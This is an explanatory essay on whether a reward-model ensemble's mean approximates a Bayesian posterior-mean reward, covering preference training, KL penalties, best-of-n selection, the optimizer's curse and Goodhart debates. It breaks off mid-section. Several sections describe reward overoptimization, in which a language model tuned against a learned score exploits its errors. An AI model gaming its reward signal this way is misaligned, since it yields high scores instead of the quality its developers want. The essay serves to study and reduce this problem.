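# Deep ensembles as approximations to Bayesian posteriors, and whether a reward-model ensemble's mean is a posterior-mean reward

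## Reward models, deep ensembles and Bayesian posteriors

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response, usually text that a language model has produced in answer to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or another AI system, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The score then stands in for human judgment while the developers tune the language model, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. The developers care about the true reward, the quantity behind the judges' choices, and the score is an estimate of it from limited data.

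A single reward network gives an estimate but no indication of how wrong it might be. A common remedy is to train several networks of the same architecture on the same comparisons, each starting from different random weights, and average their scores. This group is called a deep ensemble, and its networks are called members. The Bayesian posterior mean is an average over all the reward functions under consideration, each weighted by its probability given the data. Researchers disagree about whether the ensemble mean approximates the posterior mean. The question matters in practice because optimizing the true posterior mean would carry a guarantee against being misled by one's own estimates.

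### From comparisons to a score

Training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of y. The probability that a judge prefers y is then

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of 1 and 95% for a lead of 3. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to another score.

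To build the network, developers take an existing language model and attach a small layer that reads its final internal state and outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to reduce the log loss. For a comparison in which the judge chose y⁺ over y⁻, this is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if the score is 1 lower. Minimizing the sum of these losses is the same as maximizing the probability of the judges' choices.

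Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method into deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where people compared one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. They also already used an ensemble of reward predictors. They fitted each predictor on a random resample of the comparisons, put the predictors on a common scale and averaged them.

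### Optimizing the score

Developers use the finished score in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy. Left alone, the process can drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

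maximize (average score) − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the new and starting policies are identical. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the starting policy. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of control as of 2026.

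*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to the problem, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model overrates a response by β, the response's weight goes up by a factor of about 2.7, and by a factor of about 20 if the error is 3β. A small β means strong optimization, and it turns modest errors in the score into large errors in behavior.

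The other way is best-of-n selection. The language model produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. No weights change, but the selection in effect creates a new policy at some distance from the old one. Beirami and colleagues proved that this distance is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers had long treated that formula as exact. If only two responses are possible and they start out equally likely, the distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n gets. The formula is close when the language model is unlikely to produce the same response twice.

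With enough optimization by either method, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. This is called overoptimization. Measuring it with human judges would take many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one. Gold reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning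 had only the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Experimenters generally choose a gold model much larger than the reward models under test. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and that the gap in size imitates this. But the gold model is itself a neural network, so it may be easier for another network to copy than human preferences are.

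Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this pattern in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which is very slow because each further gain takes a multiple of the data. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slowness is better established than the exact curve. Collecting more comparisons helps, but a good deal of uncertainty about the true reward will remain at any budget that developers can afford.

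### A posterior over reward functions

A network with hundreds of millions of weights can fit the same set of comparisons with many different settings of those weights. Two settings that fit equally well may still disagree about a response unlike any in the data. Ordinary training returns one setting, which *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes as betting everything on one hypothesis. The Bayesian alternative keeps all the settings and gives each a probability.

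Write θ for the weights, D for the comparisons and r(x, y; θ) for the score under weights θ. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over weights that the modeler fixes before looking at the data, often a bell curve centered on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that weights θ assign to the choices the judges made. For a reward model it is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one for each comparison, and its negative logarithm is the total log loss from above. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

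p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

Settings that fit the comparisons well gain probability and the others lose it. To predict a new comparison, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y preferred to y′ | D) = ∫ σ(r(x, y; θ) − r(x, y′; θ)) p(θ | D) dθ.

This is the Bayesian model average. Putting the score itself inside the integral gives the posterior-mean reward:

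r̄(x, y) = ∫ r(x, y; θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a neural network of realistic size. The score depends on the weights in too complicated a way for the integrals to have a formula, and brute force is infeasible. Trying only ten values for each weight of a 600-million-weight model would mean scoring the whole dataset with 10^600,000,000 networks. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is an integral of the same kind, which is why *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introduction to the subject, calls even drawing samples from the posterior "usually intractable".

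Practitioners therefore use approximations. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and tunes it to match. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the space of weights that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the reference version for neural networks, steers the walk with gradients and doesn't need the evidence. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) explains that HMC's samples are exact in the limit of an infinitely long run. Given M samples of the weights from any method, we can estimate either integral by averaging over the M networks.

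The posterior also separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single network doesn't distinguish. Suppose a reward model gives a 60% chance that a judge will prefer a thorough answer to a medical question over a short one. If a thousand judges have compared these two answers and 600 chose the thorough one, the 60% estimate is reliable, and the remaining uncertainty is label noise. The next label is hard to predict because judges differ, and more data won't change that. If nobody has compared anything like these answers, the posterior might instead be split evenly between a reward function that gives the thorough answer a 95% chance and another that gives it 25%. The average is again 60%, but this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing the true reward function, and a few dozen comparisons would greatly reduce it.

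For the same pair, averaging scores gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 95% corresponds to a score lead of 2.94 and 25% to a lead of −1.10. The posterior-mean lead is therefore 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 72%, whereas the average of the two probabilities is 60%. Most of the literature on Bayesian neural networks is about averages of probabilities, but anyone who optimizes a reward wants the average of scores.

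### The deep-ensemble recipe

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It is short.

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and a loss whose expected value is lowest when those probabilities are the true ones. The log loss qualifies.
2. Make M copies of the network and give each its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
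3. Train every copy separately on the entire dataset, shuffled in its own random order. The copies exchange no information, so they can train in parallel.
4. For a new input, average the M outputs with equal weights.

The original deep ensemble method optionally trained on slightly perturbed inputs to smooth the predictions. It did not use the resampling that Christiano and colleagues used. A random resample of a dataset, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this loss of data hurt performance. Random starting weights and shuffling the data were enough to make the members differ.

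Lakshminarayanan and colleagues deliberately described these steps without reference to a prior or a posterior. They offered the method as "an alternative to Bayesian NNs" (neural networks) that was simpler to run and gave uncertainty estimates as good or better in their tests. They also argued that Bayesian model averaging assumes one hypothesis is correct and spreads probability over several only until the data identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better than any of them when none is correct. Wilson and Izmailov later replied that deep ensembles are a form of approximate Bayesian averaging, and researchers have continued to argue over whether to call them Bayesian.

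*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) compares the formula for a deep ensemble's mean with the formula for estimating a posterior mean from samples. The two are easy to confuse because both average the outputs of M networks. They differ in how the networks are obtained, since posterior sampling draws networks in proportion to their posterior probability, while an ensemble uses the networks that M training runs end with.

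Reward modeling adopted deep ensembles with some changes. Practitioners usually take the mean of the members' scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. To save money, they often train only small add-on layers on top of one shared language model. Ensembles are now the predominant way to estimate uncertainty in reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods.

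Some work treats the ensemble as a posterior. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies and derives a reward function from each, calls the result a "strong frequentist approximation to the Bayesian reward posterior". The evidence is a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the ensemble's variance and its squared error on three molecular-design tasks. This suggests that the members disagree more where their mean is further off, but an ensemble could show this correlation even if its mean were some way from the posterior's. Aouad and colleagues distinguish trained models from the posterior. Part of their proof uses a reward model that outputs the exact posterior mean, while their experiments use ordinary trained networks. If a developer trains M reward models on the same comparisons from different random starts, is the average of their scores a posterior-mean reward?

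## What optimizing a posterior-mean reward would guarantee

If the average of several reward models were a posterior-mean reward, optimizing it would produce the policy with the highest expected true reward given the data. The chosen response's score would also be right on average, even though the developer chose that response for its high score. Both guarantees follow directly from the definition of a posterior mean, but the conditions they depend on are hard to meet.

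### Expected reward is linear

Suppose for a moment that the developer knows the true reward function r. A policy π that answers prompt x then earns, on average,

J(π; r) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all responses y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y. In reality the developer has only a posterior over reward functions, given the comparisons D. Averaging J over that posterior gives

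E[J(π; r) | D] = Σ π(y | x) E[r(x, y) | D] = Σ π(y | x) r̄(x, y) = J(π; r̄).

The first step moves the average inside the sum, which is valid because the policy's probabilities don't depend on which reward function is true. So a policy's expected true reward equals its reward under the posterior mean r̄, and the best policy for r̄ also has the highest expected true reward. The KL penalty doesn't depend on r, so the result still holds when the developer adds it.

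Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved the same result for decisions that unfold over many steps. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, and the weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. They also showed that the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected shortfall relative to someone who knew the true reward and acted on it. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same linearity and calls the shortfall Bayesian regret. A developer who wants the highest expected reward therefore needs only the mean reward function, not the rest of the posterior.

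Optimizing the posterior mean ignores everything else about the posterior, including its spread. Suppose response A is worth 1 under every plausible reward function, while response B is worth 6 under half of them and −3.6 under the other half. B has a mean of 1.2, so a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the mean, picks B. A developer who would rather not risk the −3.6 needs a different objective, such as one that penalizes disagreement among the reward functions.

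Stuart Armstrong gives an extreme case in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). An agent knows a proxy for the true utility and believes that the proxy's error is equally likely to go either way. The possible errors cancel in the mean, so the agent maximizes the proxy as if it had no doubts. Uncertainty makes an agent that maximizes a posterior mean cautious only where it lowers that mean.

### The optimizer's curse

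The second fact solves a problem that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so if the analyst repeated the study many times, the estimates for any one option would average out to its true value. But the recommended option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated.

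If three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that this happens in general. Write V for the estimates and μ for the true values, let i* be the option with the highest estimate, and let i′ be the option that is really best. Then

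V(i*) − μ(i*) ≥ V(i*) − μ(i′) ≥ V(i′) − μ(i′).

The first inequality holds because no true value exceeds μ(i′), and the second because no estimate exceeds V(i*). The right-hand side averages zero, since the errors don't affect which option is truly best. The average disappointment on the left is therefore at least zero, and it is positive whenever errors can change which option has the highest estimate. Errors shared by all the options don't add to this disappointment, because they don't change the ranking. For example, a reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount still scores the best response highest.

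Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, update it on the estimates, and choose by posterior mean. To see why it works for rewards, let y* be any response that the developer picks using the data D. Once the data are in, y* is simply a particular response, and the expected true reward of a particular response is its posterior mean by definition. So

E[r(y*) − r̄(y*) | D] = 0.

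The rule for picking y* doesn't matter, whether it takes the best of two responses or the best of a million. An unbiased raw estimate, by contrast, is right on average over repeated errors with the truth held fixed, and that property no longer holds after selection. Smith and Winkler, quoted by a commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, attribute the difference to "proper conditioning", because the developer knows the estimates when choosing but doesn't know the truth.

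Now take 100 responses whose true rewards come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and give each a score with an independent error from the same bell curve. The highest score averages about 3.55, and the response that gets it has a true reward of about 1.77. For bell curves centered on zero, Bayes' rule comes down to one multiplication:

posterior mean = score × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

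Here the factor is 1/2, so the posterior mean correctly predicts 1.77. A developer who wrongly assumed a noise variance of 0.25 would multiply by 0.8 and predict 2.84. The table also shows the same calculation for a search over 10,000 responses.

| Average for the top-scoring response | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.55 | 5.45 |
| True reward | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| Prediction, correct noise variance of 1 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
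| Prediction, noise variance wrongly taken as 0.25 | 2.84 | 4.36 |

The wrong prediction is 1.06 too high in the smaller search and 1.63 too high in the larger one, while the correct prediction stays correct at any search size.

Halving every score does not change the ranking, so in this example the developer picks the same response either way and only the forecast improves. The best correction for forecasting can differ from the best one for choosing. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, shows that the best correction depends on whether the target is bias in the winner's estimate or regret over the choice.

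When some scores are noisier than others, using posterior means can change which response is chosen. A response with a score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.6, while one with a score of 3 and a noise variance of 4 has a posterior mean of only 0.6, so the first is chosen despite its lower score. Reward modeling is probably closer to this case, because a reward model has less evidence about responses unlike those in its training comparisons, and strong optimization tends to produce such responses.

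A developer may not know which scores are noisy. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research program AI Safety Camp, simulated options whose errors had different standard deviations, which were drawn at random and hidden from the chooser. The expected true value rose with the score up to a point and then fell back toward the prior mean, because a very high score was mostly evidence of a very large error. The best option to pick therefore had a moderate score. The correct posterior mean identifies that option, but multiplying every score by the same number would not.

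Searching more candidates never lowers the highest posterior mean found, and the expected true reward of the chosen candidate equals its posterior mean. Optimizing a true posterior mean harder therefore never lowers the expected true reward. The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, in which true reward rises and then falls, could still happen for a particular reward function, but not on average over the posterior.

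### The conditions

The guarantee needs all of the following.

1. The prior is right. The average in the guarantee runs over reward functions drawn from the prior, so the true reward function has to behave like one of those draws.
2. The likelihood is right. Judges choose with the probabilities that the model assigns to them, mistakes included.
3. The updating is exact, and it covers all the data.
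4. The choice of response uses no information about the true reward beyond those data.
5. The developer wants the highest average true reward and is indifferent to risk.

The first condition can be read subjectively, so that the prior only has to state what the developer believes. The guarantee then holds relative to those beliefs. But a bell curve over each weight of a neural network is chosen for convenience, and it would be odd to call it anyone's belief about what makes a good answer.

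Selection also makes a bad prior more harmful. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), which studies online experiments at Meta where the same data both pick the winning treatment and measure its effect, notes that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so under selection. One common defense is to learn part of the prior from the data. Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from 2007 both do this with hierarchical models, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. In the example above, if all 100 true rewards were zero, the scores would have a variance of about 1 instead of 2. A developer who knew the noise variance could work out that the responses hardly differ in true reward and shrink the scores almost to zero. This works when the options resemble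 one another, but scores on ordinary responses are much less useful for judging how far to trust a score on a strange one.

The likelihood can be wrong even when the prior is fine. If judges favor long answers whatever their quality, the Bradley–Terry formula treats that habit as evidence about reward, and exact updating concentrates the posterior on reward functions that favor length. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied conflicts between reward functions learned from two sources. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct if both observation models are right. Because a conflict suggests that at least one is wrong, they propose using a broader distribution before maximizing expected reward.

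Even when every condition is met, the guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for each possible true reward. In the example where the posterior mean is half the score, a response whose true reward is 2 gets a score of 2 on average, so its posterior mean averages 1. If the true reward is −2, the posterior mean averages −1. The posterior mean is biased for any fixed true reward other than zero, and the biases cancel only when averaged over the prior. *The E-Posterior* (2023) develops a substitute for the posterior whose assessments hold under every parameter value.

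*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) estimates the posterior mean without writing down a prior. It trains a network on many simulated tasks with known reward functions to predict a task's rewards from behavior in that task. The posterior mean minimizes expected squared error, so the network's predictions should approach it as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the global minimum of the loss, that the network family contains the posterior-mean function, and that the labeled states cover the whole space.

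The experiments in *Supervised Reward Inference* indicate how much data this takes. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it at a goal, policies trained on the true reward closed about 90% of the distance to the goal. With demonstrations that circled the wrong position, policies trained on the inferred reward closed 78% when the network had learned from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each, and 2% when it had learned from 80 tasks with 100 labeled states each. The inferred reward sometimes had false peaks in regions that the policy explored but the labeled states didn't cover.

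Each training task in that method serves as a draw from the prior, and its true reward is known. But a developer who trains a reward model on human comparisons has only one true reward function to learn about and never observes its values.

### Is the mean just another proxy?

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong argued that ordinary expected-utility maximization can handle this if the utility accounts for everything the designers know and everything they are unsure of. In Armstrong's example, an agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. The agent knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the others, but not which 100. An agent that maximizes the mean of the five known variables spends the whole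 budget on those five. An agent that also counts the 100 unknown ones spends some of the budget on other variables, but neglects those that take more of the budget to raise. An agent told that the outcome is only as good as the worst variable people care about raises all the variables. All three agents maximize an expected value, but they behave differently because of what the designers included in it.

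Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, once held a similar view but argued against it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argued that a weighted average of flawed utility functions is itself flawed, so there is no clear reason to expect it to withstand strong optimization when its components don't. The same applies to rewards. Once the developer has computed r̄, it is a single fixed function, and the optimizer optimizes it as it would any other reward model.

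The posterior mean r̄ is a fixed function that almost certainly differs from the true reward, but the derivation used only the fact that its errors, given the data, average zero at every response. In the example with 100 responses, the raw and halved scores are both fixed functions, both are wrong about nearly every response, and they rank the responses identically. On average, the raw score overrates its top choice by 1.77, while the halved score doesn't overrate it, even when it is the best of 10,000. So if the objection is that optimizing a fixed function must give misleading results, it fails against a true posterior mean.

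Demski has a better argument about how a high average can hide a bad outcome. Suppose three reward functions are equally probable. A safe response is worth 1 under each of them, and a risky one is worth 10, 10 and −15. The risky response has the higher mean, 1.67, so the optimizer chooses it. If the third function is the true one, the result is 16 worse than the safe response. Demski points out that the true utility is guaranteed some consideration only if its weight is above one half.

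Armstrong replied in the comments that this depends on the shape of the utility functions. If losing something important is catastrophic under the third function, say −100 instead of −15, the mean falls to about −27 and the safe response has the higher mean. Demski also thought that hypotheses learned from the same data would tend to agree, which makes it harder for a response to score well under some and very badly under another, but he didn't think this was enough on its own. Neither point changes the guarantee, which applies only to averages, and a developer with only one deployment to get right may reasonably want a stronger one.

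The objection is at its most serious when the developer doesn't have r̄. The Bayesian argument treats the prior as correct, Demski writes, or at least assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. *AISC team report* takes this up. Its participants derived the same zero-disappointment result for correct beliefs, and then observed that an agent with approximate beliefs is maximizing a proxy for the correct posterior mean, so that Goodhart's law returns one level up. Writing r̂ for the approximation makes the problem easy to see:

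r̂(y*) − r(y*) = [r̂(y*) − r̄(y*)] + [r̄(y*) − r(y*)].

The second bracket averages zero for any y* that the developer picks from the data, but the first bracket has no such guarantee. An optimizer that maximizes r̂ will favor responses where r̂ lies above r̄, and a harder search finds larger gaps, like the 1.06 and 1.63 in the table. A wrong prior, a wrong likelihood, inexact updating and averaging only a few members all contribute to this bracket. A deep ensemble's mean is therefore "just another proxy" to the extent that it departs from r̄ at the responses that optimization selects, even if the two agree closely on ordinary responses.

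### When the prior leaves out the truth

The worst kind of wrong prior gives the true reward function zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the judges say. A small prior probability is less serious, because a hypothesis that starts at one in a million can reach roughly even odds after about 20 comparisons that each favor it two to one. But if it agrees with its rivals on every response that the judges compare, the comparisons can't raise its probability relative to theirs.

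A prior can exclude the true reward function by omitting something that people value. If every reward function in the prior ignores a feature of the response, their average ignores it too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses a theorem that when resources are limited and every feature uses some of them, fully maximizing a proxy drives all the features it omits to their lowest possible values. In his example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, which compete for resources. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness raises happiness to 4.25 and lowers beauty to zero. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each, but rises slightly for someone who starts with 2 of each.

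In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong defends averaging over utility functions but concedes that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the designers miss a key variable. Armstrong adds that misjudging how many of the candidate variables matter tends to reduce the value achieved by a modest factor, whereas missing a variable, or misunderstanding how it matters, can lose nearly all of that value.

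A prior can also include the right feature but assume the wrong relationship between it and the reward. Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose the true reward is 2L − L²/4, which peaks at 400 words. The developer's prior contains only straight lines, r = aL, with an unknown slope a. The judges compare answers of up to 100 words, where the true curve is nearly straight, so the posterior settles on a slope of about 1.75 and fits excellently in that range. An optimizer free to choose the length will make the answer as long as it can. At 2,000 words, the posterior-mean reward is 35, but the true reward is −60. More comparisons of short answers would shrink the posterior's spread toward zero without correcting this error.

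## Decide which Bayesian claim is being made for the ensemble

An ensemble mean carries the guarantee only as far as it matches the posterior mean r̄ at the responses that optimization selects. Researchers who call deep ensembles Bayesian rarely assert this directly. They make at least three different claims, any of which can hold while the others fail:

1. The sampling claim: each member is a random draw from the posterior, so the ensemble mean is an ordinary sample average.
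2. The closeness claim: the ensemble's average lies near the Bayesian model average, wherever its members come from.
3. The learned-prior claim: for some prior, the ensemble's average is exactly the Bayesian one.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating these claims as one. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to the El Niño climate cycle, describes an ensemble as a discrete approximation of a Bayesian model average and immediately afterwards as not Bayesian in the classical sense. Both descriptions can be right, because an ensemble can be close to the Bayesian average without its members being sampled from the posterior. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise describes the deep ensemble as a promising way to approximate the posterior, but "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method".

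### Are the members samples?

The sampling claim, that each ensemble member is a sample from the posterior, is common in applied work. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse recordings, adopts it while acknowledging that the ensemble is a heuristic. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also adopts it when it uses the variance among members to estimate the posterior variance. The earlier *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) is more careful, stating that training implicitly samples from some distribution over weights and that the approximation is only as good as the match between that distribution and the posterior.

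Nothing in the training recipe aims for a match. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, work out where the members end up. Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, and if the prior is a bell curve with variance 1/λ for each weight, then

−log p(D | θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖² = −log p(θ | D) + constant.

Minimizing the penalized loss is therefore the same as maximizing the posterior density, and each training run stops at a local maximum, or mode. The ensemble replaces the posterior with M point masses of equal weight, one at the mode each run found. Substituting these point masses into the integral for the Bayesian model average gives the ensemble's formula exactly.

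Hoffmann and Elster call this a "crude approximation" because a real posterior has some width around each peak. They widen each spike into a bell curve over the weights of the last layer. This raises the epistemic variance but doesn't change the mean, because the output is linear in those weights and the deviations on either side cancel. Reward models also usually end in a linear layer, so the same remedy would change a reward ensemble's spread but not its mean.

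A posterior's peak can be some way from its mean even in a model with one weight. For example, suppose a reward model's only weight, w, is the lead of response A over response B. The prior on w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and one judge has picked A. The penalized loss, −log σ(w) + w²/50, has a single minimum at w = 2.29, which is the posterior's peak. Every ensemble member reaches it from any starting point, so the ensemble has a mean lead of 2.29 and no spread. The posterior has a mean of 3.76 and a standard deviation of 3.30, because it gives substantial probability to leads far above the peak, few of which the prior rules out.

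Without the penalty, training in the example would increase w forever, and the matching flat prior would give no proper posterior. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) notes that a flat prior has no effect on where optimization ends but may have a major effect on the Bayesian average. A developer who trains without a penalty therefore still has to say which posterior the ensemble is supposed to approximate.

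Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov, prominent defenders of the Bayesian reading, accept that an ensemble is often a silly approximation when the posterior has one peak. But they argue in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) that neural network posteriors have far more peaks than retraining will ever find. Different starting points then lead to different basins, which are regions of weight space where training leads to the same low-loss area.

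With several basins, the ensemble mean depends on how often training reaches each one. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and gives a response a reward of 1, while another holds 10% and gives it 5. The posterior-mean reward is 1.4. If training reaches the two basins equally often, the ensemble mean approaches 3, not 1.4, as members are added.

Wilson and Izmailov expect equal weights to be roughly right, because training runs end with very similar losses and the posterior should have a similar shape around each solution. But a small difference in average loss can mean a large difference in probability. If two members trained on 100,000 comparisons differ by 0.001 in average log loss, their total losses differ by 100, so the likelihood of the data is e^100, or about 10^43, times higher under the better member. Their posterior probabilities could then be equal only if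 the worse member's basin had an enormously larger volume.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that weighting ensemble members equally predicts well, but not that the posterior would weight them equally. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues used ensembles whose members each had a small spread of parameters around a trained solution. They chose the members' weights to give the best predictions on held-out images, and the weights came out almost perfectly uniform. On a scale where 1 means exactly equal, they scored 0.99997 on one dataset and 0.99999 on another.

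Few researchers defend the sampling claim in its strict form. Wild and colleagues proved that an ensemble does not converge to the posterior however many members it has, and Wilson and Izmailov agree. They add that the standard variational methods don't converge to it with more samples either, yet researchers readily call those methods Bayesian.

### Closeness without sampling

Wilson's 2019 note based the case for ensembles on how closely they approximate the predictive integral. To predict accurately, Wilson wrote, we need to evaluate the posterior at the places that contribute most to that integral. We don't need posterior samples "or even a faithful approximation to the posterior".

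Numerical integration shows how this can work. Suppose we want the average of a cubic polynomial over a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging its values at −1 and +1 gives the exact answer for every cubic, whereas using two random draws almost always gives the wrong one. The two points work because their positions were calculated, not sampled. Moving them to −2 and +2 would give an average of 4 for x² instead of the correct value, 1.

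Wilson and Izmailov apply this idea to neural networks. Most methods can use only about 10 to 100 networks, so each one should add something new to the average. Two settings of the weights from the same basin tend to make similar predictions, so the second adds little. Settings from different basins tend to make different predictions while fitting the data about equally well, and retraining from new random starts finds them efficiently. In the 2021 post, they add that exact posterior samples wouldn't even be desirable with so few networks, since some would be redundant and others would fall in regions of low density.

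This is a good reason to expect an ensemble to beat a method that uses all its compute in one basin. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found a similar result for networks that learn to imitate Bayesian prediction from many synthetic datasets. Ensembles improved the predictive score both inside and outside the training range, while a variational method confined to one basin helped only inside that range.

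But the argument doesn't bound the error. Unlike the points −1 and +1, the positions of an ensemble's members aren't calculated, and their equal weights come from the recipe rather than the shape of the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensembles lack good approximation guarantees, but point out that almost every other method in deep learning lacks them too.

Their position is comparative. They argue that all practical methods are approximate, so it makes no sense to sort them into Bayesian and non-Bayesian. Each one lies somewhere on a spectrum, and deep ensembles often lie nearer to the ideal than methods that everyone calls Bayesian. This seems right as a point about labeling methods fairly. But a reward modeler needs the ensemble mean to be close to r̄ in absolute terms, and being closer than variational inference may not be enough.

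In their first test, Wilson and Izmailov compared a deep ensemble and a variational method with an HMC reference on a small regression problem. Between clusters of data, the uncertainty of a 50-network ensemble looked much like the reference, while the variational method was extremely overconfident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but adding variational samples made almost no difference.

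An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Wilson and Izmailov's paper was not persuaded, because the experimenters had started the HMC chains from trained solutions, much as an ensemble does, and hadn't shown that the chains then moved far or converged. They had also given the fitted networks a prior 100 times wider than the distribution that generated the true weights, and assumed a fifth of the true noise. The 2021 post shows the same comparison with 10 longer chains, tuned by later HMC guidelines, and the ensemble again does better than the variational method.

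### Averaging hypotheses or combining them

Another objection is that ensembles succeed for reasons unrelated to Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrast combining models with averaging over them, a distinction that goes back to Minka's 2002 note, *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. Minka calls Bayesian averaging "soft model selection".

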